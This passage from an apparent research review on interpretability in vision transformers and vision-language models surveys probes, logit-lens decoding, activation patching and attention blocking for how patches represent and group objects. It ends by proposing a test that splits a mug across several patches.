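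In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained a 12-layer CLIP model to compare two shapes and found that after layer 6, the patches on the shapes attended almost entirely to the background. This may be a sign that information about the shapes had moved into background patches. Attention weights alone can't show that it did, because a head may also use a background patch as an attention sink, as heads in GPT-2 do with the first position.

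Registers don't seem to represent individual objects either. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) found that they encode smooth properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and colour tone. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), register vectors cluster by meaning, while the long-vector patches cluster by structure and texture. A register might therefore represent "a room with cats", which wouldn't help distinguish one cat from another.

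In the language-model part of a vision-language model, attention is again one-way, so the bottom row of patches, which comes last, could collect information from the rest of the image. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA 1.5 by stopping the bottom row from attending to the rest of the image. The model's answers about objects did not get worse, whichever layers they blocked. This is evidence against the bottom row holding a summary of the image, but an object's last patch could still collect information from the object's other patches.

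The words of the prompt come after all the image patches, and they seem to collect information about the whole image. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that models could still describe an image when the words they generated could attend to the prompt's text but not to the image.

### Decoding patches into words

Most vision transformers have no vocabulary of words, so researchers have mainly used the logit lens on patches after they enter the language model. Neo and colleagues took 170 photographs containing a large object and measured what percentage of the object's patches decoded to its name. The average in the best layer for each image was 23.7% for LLaVA 1.5 and, on a similar set, 6.5% for the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B.

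Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these figures, but requiring the exact name lowers them. As with text, the lens can return only single tokens. For example, image patches showing a patterned sweater decoded to `swe` and `diam`, probably the beginnings of "sweater" and "diamond".

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced the vocabulary with a much larger set of candidates. They ran about three million image captions through the language model, stored the hidden states of the words, and looked for the stored states closest to each image patch. This gave an interpretable description for an average of 68% of patches across 15 vision-language models, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for matching against input embeddings.

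GPT-5 judged which patches were interpretable, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human raters. It accepted a patch if any of the five closest words fit, even if that word described something elsewhere in the image. The 68% is therefore not the share of patches whose closest words describe the object in the patch itself.

The researchers also found that patches entering the language model most resemble its representations of words in the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16. A split word takes several layers to reach a similar form. For patches, much of that early processing seems to happen before they enter the language model, presumably in the vision transformer and the converter between the two models.

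These readouts identify the type of object a patch belongs to. If an image shows two cats and the patches on both decode to "cat", the readout is correct but doesn't show whether the model represents them as two separate animals.

Patchscopes might go further. Ghandeharioun and colleagues allow the hidden state to come from one model and the prompt to run in another, if a function maps between them. A vision-language model already has such a function in its converter. No one seems to have used the method to study object grouping yet. Prompting for the name of the inserted patch would again return only "cat", so the prompt would also have to include the photograph and a question about which cat the patch came from. Even a correct answer would be ambiguous, because the language model might group the patches while answering.

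### Editing the patches of an object

Lepori and colleagues applied activation patching to vision transformers using a simple task. Each image contained two coloured shapes, and the model had to decide whether they matched in both shape and colour. In the CLIP model, attention between patches within a shape peaked at layer 3, and attention between the two shapes peaked at layer 6. They call these the perceptual and relational stages. The order resembles the stages proposed for language models, in which detokenization comes before work on larger units.

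They then searched for directions in the hidden states that encode colour or shape, and copied only that part from an object in another image. If two squares differed in colour, copying in the matching colour could change the model's answer from "different" to "same". These edits worked in the early layers but did no better than chance from layer 5 on. So the early layers hold each object's colour and shape at that object's patches, and the model uses them there.

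This is evidence more about an object's properties than about grouping. Because methods from text assume meaningful units, the researchers aligned each shape with the patch grid. They also chose which patches to edit. In models with patches of 14 or 16 pixels, each shape filled a two-by-two block, so heads that simply attend to neighbouring patches could produce the early peak.

In a more informative experiment, they trained a vision transformer from scratch on the task, and it reached 76.5% accuracy on test images. When the training also rewarded attention within objects in the early layers and between objects in later layers, accuracy rose to 93.9%. Working on each object before comparing them evidently helps, although here the reward indicated which patches formed an object.

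Editing only the patches of an object can miss part of what the model represents about it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of three coloured squares in a row and asked about the square to the left or right of another. They replaced the vectors of the left square with those of a square of the same colour that had been on the right in another image, and vice versa. This did not reliably change the answer, but when they also replaced the strip of background in line with each square, the model chose the square on the opposite side.

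A probe could recover the order from the squares almost perfectly. But editing only the squares left the old order in the background, and the model relied on it. In photographs, strengthening the directions for order across all patches corrected 54.5% of the 2-billion-parameter version's mistakes about where objects were, compared with 13.1% for random directions.

Information about an object's type stays closer to the object. Neo and colleagues replaced selected patches with an average vector and checked whether LLaVA still mentioned the object when describing the image.

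| Patches replaced | Average number | Descriptions that lost the object |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% |
| The object's own and their neighbours | 33.4 | 72% |
| Random | 40 | 2% |
| Those with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% |

Every image contained only one object of the type in question, so the experiment can't show where a model stores the information that distinguishes two cats in the same image. If much of that information is about location, as the attention addresses and position IDs both suggest, some of it may be in the background tokens.

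The last token of the prompt is also a less useful place to patch than it is in text. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on pictures such as a blue banana and found that patching only the last token did not work, because visual information is spread over many image patches. Cui's group succeeded at the last token, but only from layer 20 of 28, after the language model had already identified the object the question was about.

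### Blocking attention

Yang's group blocked attention between the letters of a word and showed that early attention combines them. Neo and colleagues used the same technique on a later step. When they blocked attention from an object and its neighbouring patches to the last token of the prompt, LLaVA kept 67% of its performance. Among the narrower ranges of layers they tried, the middle-to-late ones mattered most. This shows that the language model uses information from the object mainly in those layers, long after the vision transformer has finished processing the patches.

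The experiment on letters could be adapted to images by blocking attention among one cat's patches inside the vision transformer, then checking whether a probe can still group them. But attention patterns can indicate that two patches belong together even when the patches don't attend to each other. In one DINOv2 head, the attention between two patches predicted whether they belonged to the same individual with an AUROC of 0.738, while comparing where the two patches attend gave 0.807. Blocking attention within the cat might therefore leave part of the grouping intact if its patches can still attend to a common region outside it.

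| Method | What it needs | Use on grouping in images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labels for which patches belong together | Yes | Up to 90.2% accuracy, but closeness and class help the probe |
| Logit lens | A vocabulary that fits the hidden states | Only to name patches | Finds the type of some patches, not the individual |
| Patchscopes | A model that can put a hidden state into words | Apparently none | None yet |
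| Activation patching | Two matched inputs and a known place to patch | Partly | Colour and shape can be exchanged in early layers; a changed query redirects one head to another person |
| Ablation | A part to remove and a measure of grouping | Yes | Removing outline-sensitive heads often hurts a grouping probe more on intact shapes |
| Attention masking | Knowledge of which positions exchange information | Only on how a language model reads objects | Reading happens mostly in middle-to-late layers |

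### A proposed test: one patch or several

The experiments by Busigin and Pinter depend on a single-token form, and the closest thing in an image is an object small enough to fit into one patch. Researchers could show a vision transformer the same mug twice, once inside a single patch and once spanning a hundred. For each patch $i$ of the large mug, they would measure

$$s_i = \cos\left(h_i^{\ell}(\text{large}),\; h^{\ell}(\text{small})\right)$$

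If the model assembles the mug from its pieces, $s_i$ should rise over the early layers and end up higher than the similarity to a small vase or a small shoe.

This is a proposal, and none of the vision studies above makes the comparison. Lepori and colleagues come closest, since their shapes fill one patch in models with 32-pixel patches and four in the others. But those are different models, so their hidden states can't be compared directly.

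The obvious confound is lost detail. A mug that fits in one patch of 14 by 14 pixels has at most 196 pixels, while a mug that covers a hundred patches has up to 19,600. The two pictures therefore don't contain the same information, whereas `_ta | ble` and `_table` spell the same word. A low score might only mean that the small mug was unrecognisable. The large mug also leaves less background in view and may look nearer. Singal found that binding weakens on large objects, so a low score at the mug's edges could reflect the distance between patches rather than a failure to recognise the mug.

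The small mug may also not be a good standard. The model learned an embedding for `_table` from every occurrence of that token in its training text, but it has no such embedding for an image of a mug and has to recognise the small one from its pixels.

A better version would keep the object the same size and move it half a patch both horizontally and vertically, so it falls across four patches instead of one. This would split the object without changing its pixels, as when a word is artificially split into more tokens. A model with 32-pixel patches would preserve more detail, and researchers could restrict the test to objects that the model classifies correctly when they fit into one patch. Moving the object by a whole patch would be a control, because it changes the object's location without splitting it.

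A high score would show that the model can recognise a type of object from its pieces, but not that it groups the pieces together, because a second, identical mug elsewhere in the image would match just as well. Researchers could add that second mug and check whether each set of four pieces best matches an unsplit mug in the same place, but the model could pass this test by encoding location alone.
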